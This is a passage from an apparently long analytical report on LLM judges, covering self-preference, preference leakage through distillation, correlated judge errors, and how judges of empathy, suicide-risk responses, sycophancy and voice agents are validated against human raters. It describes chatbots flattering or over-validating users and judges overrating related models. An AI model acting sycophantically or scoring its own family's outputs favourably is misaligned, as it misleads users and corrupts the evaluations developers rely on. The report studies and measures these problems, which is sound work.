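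Real differences in quality do not seem to explain why judges favour models from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their analysis, the effect hardly changed. But those verdicts came from only two people, who agreed on about two-thirds of the cases, so they could have missed a small difference in quality.

Familiarity may explain much of the same-family effect. The judges assigned tokens (words or pieces of words) about twice as high a probability in text from related models. Accounting for this reduced the effect by 61 per cent. The researchers warn that this does not show familiarity is the cause, since good writing might also be easier for a judge to predict.

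Like the smaller table, the method can't distinguish quality from a bias that all the judges share. If all four overrate something in Qwen's answers, the excess raises b.

### How a judge's preferences reach a chatbot

A chatbot can acquire a judge's preferences through shared pretraining text or base weights. It can also acquire them if its developer trains it on the judge's answers, which is called distillation, or trains it to produce the kind of answers the judge prefers.

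Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *Preference Leakage*. They define preference leakage as a judge overrating a "student" model because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. They distinguish three kinds of relationship: the judge and the data writer may be the same model, one may inherit from the other through training, or both may belong to the same family.

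In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these copies against one another on two standard sets of questions.

For two students and their two related judges, the preference leakage score is

score = ½ [(R₁ − M₁)/M₁ + (R₂ − M₂)/M₂]

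R is a student's win rate according to its related judge, and M is the average of its win rates from both judges. The score therefore measures how far R exceeds M as a proportion of M, not in percentage points. If each student's average win rate is 50 per cent, a score of 23.6 per cent means that each wins about 62 per cent of its comparisons according to its related judge and about 38 per cent according to the other.

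The table gives the average scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When a judge's student wrote the training data for a new student, the judge favoured the new student almost as much as the first. This leakage also rose steadily with the share of related data in the training mix, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared.

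The score was 16.4 per cent for students of Llama and Gemini, but −0.1 per cent for students of GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues treat the second pair as an exception. Its near-zero score could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and both overrated both students. The score compares the two judges, so it would be near zero in either case.

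Training on a judge's preferences caused less leakage than training on its answers. The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and it produced a leakage score of 5.2 per cent. This result is the closest to what happens when a developer uses a judge's scores as a reward signal, but it comes from one fairly mild procedure with two sampled answers per prompt. Longer training against a judge might produce more leakage.

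When the researchers asked the judges to identify answers from their own students, accuracy was between 30 and 53 per cent, about as good as guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82 per cent of the time. The students' answers therefore carried clear traces of their training, and the judges could favour those traces without being able to identify them.

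Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and larger on subjective ones. This is a problem for developers who use LLM judges to score subjective qualities such as warmth or responsiveness.

### When a model judges its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own or its family's outputs higher than their quality warrants. A high score for its own answer is not enough to show it, because the answer may be good. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate the two by subtracting an outside estimate of quality:

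DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the "gold" judges give them

The gold judges were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, whose votes were combined. In one comparison between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen's answers had a win rate of 52.3 per cent when Qwen judged, 50.0 per cent when Llama judged and 54.5 per cent when the gold judges did. Measured against the gold judges' vote, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's figure alone would suggest slight self-preference.

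Larger models had DBG scores much closer to zero. When Qwen models of different sizes judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 41.7 per cent for the smallest and 2.1 per cent for one with 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more fairly because they are more capable.

However, the smallest model's score may have little to do with self-preference. If the gold judges gave its answers a win rate of 5 per cent, a judge that tossed a coin would give them 50 per cent, for a DBG score of 45 per cent, without preferring either model's answers. The DBG score cannot distinguish self-preference from incompetence when the judge's own answers are much worse than its opponent's.

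The gold judges are also language models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which reuses the data, describes them as neutral because they are unrelated to the models under test. The gold judges may still have learned some of the same preferences from public text. If they and the tested judge overrate an answer equally, the subtraction hides the error. Chen and colleagues compared the gold verdicts with human ones on 100 pairs of answers. The overall win rates were close, at 66 and 63 per cent, but only 74 per cent of the individual verdicts matched.

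Another of their experiments shows how reducing self-preference can leave shared error unchanged or even increase it. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on the same set of conversations, and the Llama model's DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 per cent. The models may have become fairer, or so alike that neither had a distinctive style left to favour.

### Errors shared across companies

Using judges from different companies may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher error correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but also between more accurate models. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the company now matters rather little.

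*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between judges' errors, r, into an effective number of independent judges:

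effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine judges and an average correlation of .39, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would give only 1/.39, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much averaging reduces error, so it does not mean that any two of the judges could replace all nine.

The nine judges gave unanimous verdicts on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1 per cent) were wrong. Kohli calculated that independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On a second set of items, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

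Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family (about .44 on average) than between models from different families (about .39). The highest correlation, .60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of judges to 1.9.

Items that are hard for everyone would make errors correlate even between unrelated judges, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Kohli also estimated an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten people, which suggests people's errors are more independent. That comparison is rough, because the correct answer was whatever most of the people chose, so an assumption they all shared would have counted as correct.

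Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on pairs of answers with known preferences. On average, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged about 92 per cent of 400 pairs correctly, but their errors correlated at .56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs about safety, accuracy was 71 per cent and the correlation was .60. In a larger group that included three Gemini models, errors correlated at .42 between models from different companies and .40 among the Gemini models.

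Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. Suppose 5 per cent of the pairs have the wrong label, and each judge makes independent errors on 4 per cent. All the judges would usually seem wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Their measured accuracy would be about 91 per cent and their measured error correlation about .51, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors that a few bad labels mattered less.

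Kohli's results also show strong correlations across companies, and they are less open to this objection because so many people labelled each item. Neither study tested scores for conversations. Leakage was worse on subjective questions, so developers have little reason to expect judges of tact to be more independent.

### Judges from other families

The simplest remedy for own-family favour is to stop a company's judge from scoring its own chatbot. In the two-judge table, that leaves a 4.9 from judge B for chatbot A and a 4.8 from judge A for chatbot B. These scores come from different judges, so a difference in severity could still decide which chatbot ranks higher. A better remedy is to have a judge from a third family score both chatbots.

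The developer also needs to know that the third judge is unrelated to the chatbots. Companies rarely publish everything they trained a model on, and a judge with a different brand name may have been trained on answers from one of the chatbots.

Hossain and colleagues found that combining strong and weak models reduced shared errors more than combining models from different companies, because the errors of leading models correlated at only .07 with those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

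However, the weaker judges also made more errors. On the general pairs, a majority vote of all eleven judges was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On the safety pairs, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the larger panel did better, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent. A developer would have to test the panel on human-scored cases to know whether including weaker judges helps.

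### Rewriting replies in a neutral style

If judges favour a familiar style, a developer could have another model rewrite all the replies in one style before scoring. Chen and colleagues rewrote answers by two Llama models in this way, and the smaller model's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 per cent. In a similar test, Li and colleagues removed stylistic features from answers by student models of GPT and Gemini, which reduced leakage from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

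Paraphrasing made the judges agree more closely, but it did not make them more accurate when their verdicts were checked against human ones. Error bias measures how much more often a judge wrongly prefers the related student than wrongly prefers its opponent. It was 17.8 without any remedy and 18.7 after paraphrasing.

Rewriting is especially risky for conversations, because style is part of what the judge should score. A neutral version of "I'm so sorry, that must be terrifying" may lose the warmth that the rubric is meant to measure. Rewriting works better as a test of the judge. If changing only the tone of a chatbot's reply changes its score for answering the user's question, the judge is probably rewarding the tone.

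### Statistical correction without human scores

Some methods adjust judges' scores by comparing them with one another. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. Ten models rated their own and one another's answers. Before the correction, their ratings of themselves ranged from 21 per cent below to 56 per cent above the ratings the others gave them, and afterwards from 15 per cent below to 4 per cent above. The average correlation with human rankings rose from .65 to .81.

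This improvement makes sense if the judges' individual biases point in different directions, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. In the shared-error model, the average of an unlimited number of judges is T + C, which correlates with true quality at only .71, so pulling a judge towards that average removes P but leaves C.

More sophisticated voting methods have the same limit. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating their typical mistakes, but the stable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

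### Human scores for each chatbot

Human scores can reveal both own-family favour and shared error, because they come from outside the models' lineage. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses them in a regression that can be simplified to

judge's score = severity + β × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for family's answers + error

The human score stands in for quality, and β allows the judge to use more or less of the scale than people do. If two conversations have the same human score but the judge gives its own chatbot's conversation more points, the extra points count as a bonus.

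Correcting shared error requires human scores for each chatbot, because judges may overrate one and not another. In the two-chatbot example, experts would find that both judges overrate chatbot A's replies and that an outside judge scores chatbot B about right. A single correction from a mixed set of anchors would lower both chatbots' scores equally and leave chatbot A ahead.

The number of conversations that experts need to score depends on how small a difference between chatbots matters. Suppose the gap between the judge's score and the experts' score varies between conversations with a standard deviation of one point. With 50 human-scored conversations per chatbot, the correction to the difference between two chatbots has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2 points. That is enough to detect an error of 0.6, but not to decide whether a lead of 0.1 is real. Reducing the standard error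 to 0.05 would take 800 conversations per chatbot.

The developer should also collect new human scores after using the judge to train a chatbot. Training rewards whatever the judge overrates, so the new version may produce more of it than the version the experts scored.

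## How judges of AI conversational behaviour are validated today

Human scores for each chatbot are the best check on an LLM judge, and several research groups have collected them to test judges of conversation. The raters range from licensed clinicians with special training to members of the research team.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison. It uses 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three communication experts, three language models and a group of paid online workers scored the conversations on 21 dimensions from four frameworks. The experts co-wrote the study and had only a brief introduction to the frameworks.

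VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. One language model plays the user and another rates the chatbot on five dimensions, including whether it asks about suicidal thoughts and whether it encourages people to rely on AI instead of human help. In the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations after training and calibration, without knowing which chatbot they were rating.

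OpenAI's HealthBench covers medical conversations in general. Physicians and GPT-4.1 each marked whether replies met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements.

Two other instruments measure sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than it should. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, which labels behaviours such as validating the user's emotions in replies to requests for personal advice. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gave each whole conversation one score for sycophancy and another for whether the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately.

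Finally, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations.

| Instrument | Scale | Human raters | Humans with one another | Judge with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy frameworks | 3, 5 or 7 points | Three communication experts | Median weighted kappa .58 | Median weighted kappa .60 |
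| VERA-MH | Best Practice, Suboptimal, High Potential for Harm, Not Relevant | Six clinicians, three per conversation | Alpha .77 | Alpha .77 to .82 |
| HealthBench | Met or not met | 186 physicians | Split on 22.5% of cases | Macro F1 .71 |
| ELEPHANT | Present or absent | Three students and researchers who knew the project | Fleiss' kappa at least .63 | Kappa at least .65 |
| FIGS | 1 to 4 | Human annotators | Weighted kappa .60 and .61 | Weighted kappa .63 and .66 on held-out cases |
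| Voice-agent metrics | Proportions and counts | Three trained annotators | Compared only on averages | Compared only on averages |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Macro F1 averages how well a judge identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones.

HealthBench's agreement figures look weaker after correcting for chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, so they would agree 65 per cent of the time by chance alone. They agreed on about 78 per cent of cases, which gives a kappa of about .38.

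### Comparing a judge with several experts at once

In some of these studies, the judge seems to agree with people better than people agree with one another, partly because of how the researchers made the comparison. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with one another in pairs, but compared the judge with the median of all three experts. The experts' individual mistakes partly cancel out in the median, so anyone would agree better with it than with a single expert.

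A rough calculation shows how much this helps. If the experts use the scale alike and each pair has a weighted kappa of .58, the variance of their average is (1 + 2 × .58)/3 = .72 times the variance of one expert's scores. A fourth expert of the same quality would then have a weighted kappa of 2 × .58/(1 + .72) = .67 with that average. The judge reached .60, so it was probably slightly worse than a fourth expert would have been.

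For a fairer comparison, Bentley and colleagues also treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians. Alpha fell only from .77 to .76, so GPT-4o was nearly as consistent with the clinicians as they were with one another.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on the choice of test cases. The FIGS judge had a weighted kappa of .75 with human sycophancy labels on a validation set but only .63 on a held-out set, and the held-out figure is the better guide to its agreement on new cases.

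Cheng and colleagues tested ELEPHANT's judge, GPT-4o, on samples split equally between replies it had labelled positive and replies it had labelled negative. This tests both labels properly, but GPT-4o labelled about 90 per cent of chatbot replies as accepting the user's framing of the problem. If 83 per cent of its positive labels and 83 per cent of its negative labels are correct, its kappa is .66 on a balanced sample but only .41 on replies like these.

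### Seeing an act and deciding whether it was needed

Agreement on empathy varied widely between dimensions. The table shows some of the highest and lowest results, with the median of the three expert pairs in the third column.

| Dimension | What the rater decides | Experts with one another | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Advice | How much practical support the responder gave | .77 | .74 |
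| Explorations | Whether the reply explores the person's experiences and feelings | .76 | .76 |
| Encouraging Elaboration | How far the supporter asked questions and drew the person out | .69 | .86 |
| Empathy | Whether the replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings | .53 | .35 |
| Dismissing Emotions | How far the supporter dismissed the person's feelings | .49 | .17 |
| Demonstrating Understanding | How far the supporter showed understanding by paraphrasing | .43 | .59 |
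| Interpretations | Whether the reply communicates an understanding of the person | .29 | .59 |

Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed most on dimensions with clear signs in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. To judge whether a reply communicates understanding, a rater has to guess what the supporter meant and how the other person would take it, because the transcript contains neither.

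They conclude that language models are generally reliable where experts are reliable. Dismissing Emotions is a worrying exception. The experts agreed moderately well, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Gemini, with kappas between .05 and .14. A panel of all three would probably have done badly too. But if few supporters were dismissive, disagreements on a handful of conversations could have lowered kappa a great deal.

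Dividing a broad quality into narrow questions can make it easier to score. In the current version of VERA-MH, the LLM judge answers up to 35 questions one at a time, mostly with yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this structure made ratings more consistent, both among clinicians and between clinicians and LLM judges.

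But raters can also disagree about concrete acts, such as referring someone to a doctor or a crisis line. In VERA-MH, at least one clinician dissented on 34 per cent of the ratings for Guides to Human Care, compared with 25 per cent across all five dimensions. In HealthBench, physicians split most often on criteria about seeking missing context (30 per cent) and referring emergencies (26 per cent), and least often on criteria about hedging (19 per cent). Raters can easily see whether a chatbot made a referral, but they probably disagree about whether the situation called for one.

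Clearer wording may help only a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement on criteria with more evaluative language, but a model that combined evaluative language with the lengths of the criterion and the reply explained only about 1 per cent of the disagreement.

The voice-agent study shows a similar problem. People and judges gave similar average scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns, but in telecom conversations the average human score for safety with irreversible actions was four to six times as high as the judges'. Singh and colleagues think the judges scored calls transferred to a person inconsistently, sometimes treating the transfer as sensible caution and sometimes as a failure to finish the job. They describe people as the stricter raters on safety, but if a higher score means safer behaviour, as their explanation implies, the judges were stricter.

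Even counting can require judgement. In one set of telecom conversations, three annotators counted how many turns the agent took to recover from an error. Their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9, perhaps because they disagreed about when it had recovered.

The voice-agent figures need some caution because they are averages over a set of conversations, which cannot show whether a judge and a person agreed about any one of them. Some human scores for recall are above 1, though recall should be a proportion. One annotator's retail scores are also identical in all three test configurations.

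### What the overall figure for suicide risk hides

The alphas of .77 to .82 for VERA-MH's judges pool all five dimensions, although ratings differ widely between dimensions. According to the published counts, GPT-4o rated 50 per cent of conversations High Potential for Harm on Confirms Risk, 56 per cent on Guides to Human Care and 3 per cent on Follows AI Boundaries. It never gave that rating on Detects Potential Risk or Supportive Conversation.

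If two raters flagged conversations as harmful at random, but at these rates for each dimension, their pooled alpha for flagged or not flagged would be .38. The real raters did much better, but pooling may still have raised their figures, as it seems to with CLASS scores. Bentley and colleagues published separate alphas for each dimension in a supplement and warned that they vary and are less certain.

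GPT-4o's ratings also don't show whether it can recognise a dangerously unsupportive reply, because almost all its warnings concerned a missing question or a missing referral. The 90 conversations may have included few, if any, cases in which a chatbot asked the right question and gave the right telephone number but blamed the user for feeling suicidal.

The judge with the highest alpha did not catch the most harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an alpha of .82 with the clinicians' majority ratings but missed 23 per cent of the cases that the majority rated High Potential for Harm. GPT-5.2 had an alpha of .78 and missed 15 per cent. The difference could be due to chance.

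Average severity can mislead in the same way. GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' majority in 6.6 per cent of ratings and more lenient in 6.6 per cent, but the balance differed by dimension. It was more often too harsh than too lenient on Guides to Human Care (13 per cent against 5), and more often too lenient than too harsh on Follows AI Boundaries (16 per cent against 12) and Confirms Risk (11 per cent against 7).

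The simulated users were a weaker part of the test than the judges. Clinicians' impressions of how openly a user disclosed distress matched the intended level 37 per cent of the time. When clinicians disagreed with the intended level of suicide risk, they nearly always rated it lower, so the test may contain fewer high-risk users than its designers planned. The judges agreed better with clinicians when the risk was imminent and the user disclosed it openly.

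### When warmth counts as a fault

The judges in ELEPHANT and FIGS agree reasonably well with people, but they can give opposite verdicts on the same reply. ELEPHANT labels emotional validation whenever it is present. Cheng and colleagues found it in 76 per cent of eight chatbots' replies to open-ended questions, compared with 22 per cent of replies written by people. They treat the gap as a sign of sycophancy.

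Pulipaka and colleagues object that some users need sympathy. Someone who has just been humiliated for insisting that the earth is flat should be told that it is round, but also deserves some kindness. When they tested ELEPHANT on replies they had designed, it flagged validation in every appropriately warm reply. Deliberately cold replies got a nearly perfect validation score of .025, but 57 per cent of them failed the FIGS standard for acknowledging the user.

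FIGS has the judge test whether a reply's warmth is real by ignoring the warm words and checking whether the rest still addresses the particular user. On a scale from 1 (a pass) to 4 (the worst score), a reply that could have gone to anyone gets a 3. If the user repeats the concern and the chatbot misses it again, the score is 4.

The chatbot that gave five calming tips to the woman whose father was in hospital would probably do badly on this test, because apart from the words "this must be terrifying", its reply could have gone to anyone with a racing heart. An ELEPHANT judge would flag those sympathetic words themselves.

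The choice of instrument can change a developer's decision. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight chatbots to put accuracy first. With that instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate for sycophancy fell from 64 to 7 per cent, but its failure rate for acknowledging users rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in the other failure rate.

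In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues compare chatbots with people and do not claim that a chatbot should never validate anyone's feelings. They also acknowledge that some users want validation. The FIGS results depend on the FIGS judge, so they cannot show which definition is better. To find out, researchers would need to know how users fared after warm and cold replies.

### Clinicians who disagree about one reply

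The most common disagreement among VERA-MH's clinicians was also the most extreme, between Best Practice and High Potential for Harm. It accounted for 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians. Since each conversation had three raters, the published counts imply that this disagreement occurred in 32 of the 450 ratings, or about 7 per cent.

The rubric makes such splits likely because the worst answer to any one question sets the rating for the whole dimension. In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his family would be better off without him. The chatbot asks whether he is thinking about suicide, and he replies, "Not really, I'm just exhausted." It urges him to ring his sister tonight and see his doctor, but does not mention a crisis line.

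Under the rubric, a chatbot that fails to provide crisis resources "when indicated" has High Potential for Harm. One clinician might rate the reply Best Practice, reasoning that a crisis line was not indicated because the man had answered a direct question and had someone to ring. Another might think that "not really" does not answer the question, and that leaving out the number could lead to his death.

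One possible explanation is that one of the clinicians made a mistake. The rubric was presumably written with some threshold in mind, and better training or a definition of "indicated" would make the two ratings agree. One detail of the VERA-MH data fits this explanation. A psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have been the lone dissenter in about 38 of the 113 two-to-one splits, but this happened only seven times. The other raters may have made more mistakes, but they may also have had different standards from one another.

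On the other reading, both clinicians understand the reply and the rubric but weigh the dangers differently. One worries that an automatic referral will make the man feel dismissed and end the conversation, while the other would accept many needless referrals to avoid one missed emergency. A stricter definition of "indicated" would make their ratings match, but only if it reflected one clinician's tolerance for risk rather than the other's.

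The empathy study contains a likely example of the second kind. On Interpretations, two experts had a weighted kappa of .62 with each other, but the third had only .26 and .29 with them. On Explorations, in the same 50 conversations, the third expert had kappas of .76 and .74 with the other two, so carelessness does not explain the disagreement. That expert probably had a different idea of what it means to communicate understanding. The median mostly followed the other two, so the judge's .59 on this dimension gives little indication of how well it would match the third.

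HealthBench provides evidence on a much larger scale, and physicians had separately tagged some of its prompts for uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. So some disagreement comes from poorly specified cases, which test writers can fix. But even missing context explained only about 3 per cent of the variance, and the tags did not identify differences in values.

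Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variance of the physicians' scores. Criteria accounted for 15.8 per cent and physicians' general leniency for 2.4 per cent. They interpret the remaining 81.8 per cent mainly as disagreement about particular cases. However, their model has no separate term for cases, so this share also includes real differences in quality that the physicians agreed on.

The rate at which physicians disagreed can be used to estimate how much of the variance is disagreement about particular cases and how much is agreed differences between cases. For yes-or-no scores, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two raters disagree. That rate was about .22, so the variance within cases was about .11, or 61 per cent of the total of .18. Little of this comes from some physicians being generally stricter or more lenient than others. After subtracting that part, disagreement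 about particular cases is still the largest share of the total variance, at about 59 per cent, while agreed differences between cases account for about 23 per cent.

A developer can test what explains a particular disagreement. The developer could supply any missing facts, clarify the rule, and have the clinicians rescore the man's conversation some weeks later without seeing their earlier ratings. A clinician who changes the rating for no clear reason was probably inconsistent. If both give the same ratings as before, and each can explain the other's reasons, they more likely disagree about values.

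It makes sense to look for rating mistakes first, because they are easy to correct, and then publish any disagreement that remains. VERA-MH's majority ratings leave out this disagreement, so a reply that two clinicians consider safe and one considers dangerous gets the same reference rating as a reply that all three consider safe. Users and regulators might reasonably want to know which replies the clinicians disagreed about.

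Other clinicians may disagree more than the six in the study, who all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared rules about risk may have increased agreement among the six.

### Related judges and changing versions

People wrote all the replies in the empathy study, so no judge could favour its own model family. This also means the study cannot show how fairly the judges would score chatbots. The judges' prompt included a guide to empathic communication, which said to validate feelings before offering solutions. That order might suit a person who wants to talk, but it could lead a judge to overrate the reply to the woman who needed to know whether to drive that night.

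In the VERA-MH study, three of the four judges were made by companies whose chatbots they rated. GPT-4o agreed more closely with the clinicians on its own conversations (alpha = .92) than on Gemini 3's (.71). Favouritism probably doesn't explain the difference, since an alpha of .92 means GPT-4o's ratings differed little from the clinicians', and the clinicians also agreed best with one another on GPT-4o's conversations. Bentley and colleagues still advise developers not to use a model to judge itself and to consider pooling several judges.

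GPT-4o also judged itself in the ELEPHANT study and rated itself among the most sycophantic models. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because an unrelated judge might have rated it even worse. The FIGS judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, also scored a chatbot from its own family. Two of the chatbots tested in FIGS helped to prepare the scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash helped to write them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash helped to select them. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that DeepSeek's failure rate may be somewhat too high because the selection favoured scenarios on which it failed.

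Validation results can also become outdated. The VERA-MH clinicians rated conversations with ten simulated users and at most 20 turns. The current version has 100 simulated users, recommends up to 30 turns and asks the judge a revised set of questions. Belli and colleagues cite the earlier agreement figures as a reason to trust the current version. That is a reasonable starting point, but the clinicians did not rate these longer conversations, and Bentley and colleagues call for validating each new release.

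Bentley and colleagues checked for drift among the clinicians. Alpha was .81 after the first 30 conversations, .78 after 60 and .77 after all 90. These figures are cumulative, so alpha for the later batches alone was probably about .75. However, each batch came from a different chatbot, so alpha could have fallen because the later conversations were harder to rate.

ELEPHANT has changed as other researchers have adopted it. The original covered five behaviours, while *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a later version with four. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) kept the prompts for three of these but replaced the single judge with a majority vote of three judges. Cheng and colleagues' agreement figures for GPT-4o may not apply to that panel.

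When Pulipaka and colleagues reran SycEval, another sycophancy test, one grader flagged 93 answers and another flagged 40 from the same set. For FIGS, the researchers released a fixed package with an open-weight judge and simulated user so that later researchers can use exactly the same versions.

### Evidence from outside the scores

Only the empathy study compared raters with the people who had received the support. On six dimensions, such as feeling understood or cared for, the median weighted kappa with recipients' own ratings was .33 for online workers and .11 for experts. Training a judge to match experts could therefore make it agree less with what recipients say they felt.

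Kumar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that recipients and online workers may both have rated generously out of politeness. Weighted kappa is lower when one group of raters is consistently harsher than the other, so the experts may have ranked the replies much as the recipients did but scored them lower.

The last table compares the six instruments on the checks that observation systems use. None of the instruments has master scores that experts settled by discussing each case. The voice-agent project sent disputed conversations to a senior annotator, but its main comparison with the judges used scores from only one of the three original annotators.

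| Check | Empathy frameworks | VERA-MH | HealthBench | ELEPHANT | FIGS | Voice-agent metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | Experts, minimal training | Yes, with calibration | Physicians | Project insiders, after a pilot round | Human annotators | Yes |
| Master scores | Median of three | Majority of three | Individual physicians' labels | Majority of three | Human labels | One annotator's averages |
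| Chance-corrected agreement by dimension | Yes | In a supplement | Macro F1 instead | Minimum values in the main paper | Yes, for both scores | Not reported |
| Severity | Average ratings compared | Yes, by dimension | Physicians' leniency only | Not in the main paper | Not in the main paper | Ratios of averages |
| Version monitoring | Not reported | Clinicians checked for drift; new version needs validation | Not reported | Not reported | Judge and simulated user fixed | Two judge models compared |
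| Outcome evidence | Recipients' own ratings | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unrelated judge | Yes, as people wrote the replies | One of four | Judge from the benchmark's maker | No, GPT-4o also judged itself | No, one chatbot from the judge's family | Both judges from OpenAI |
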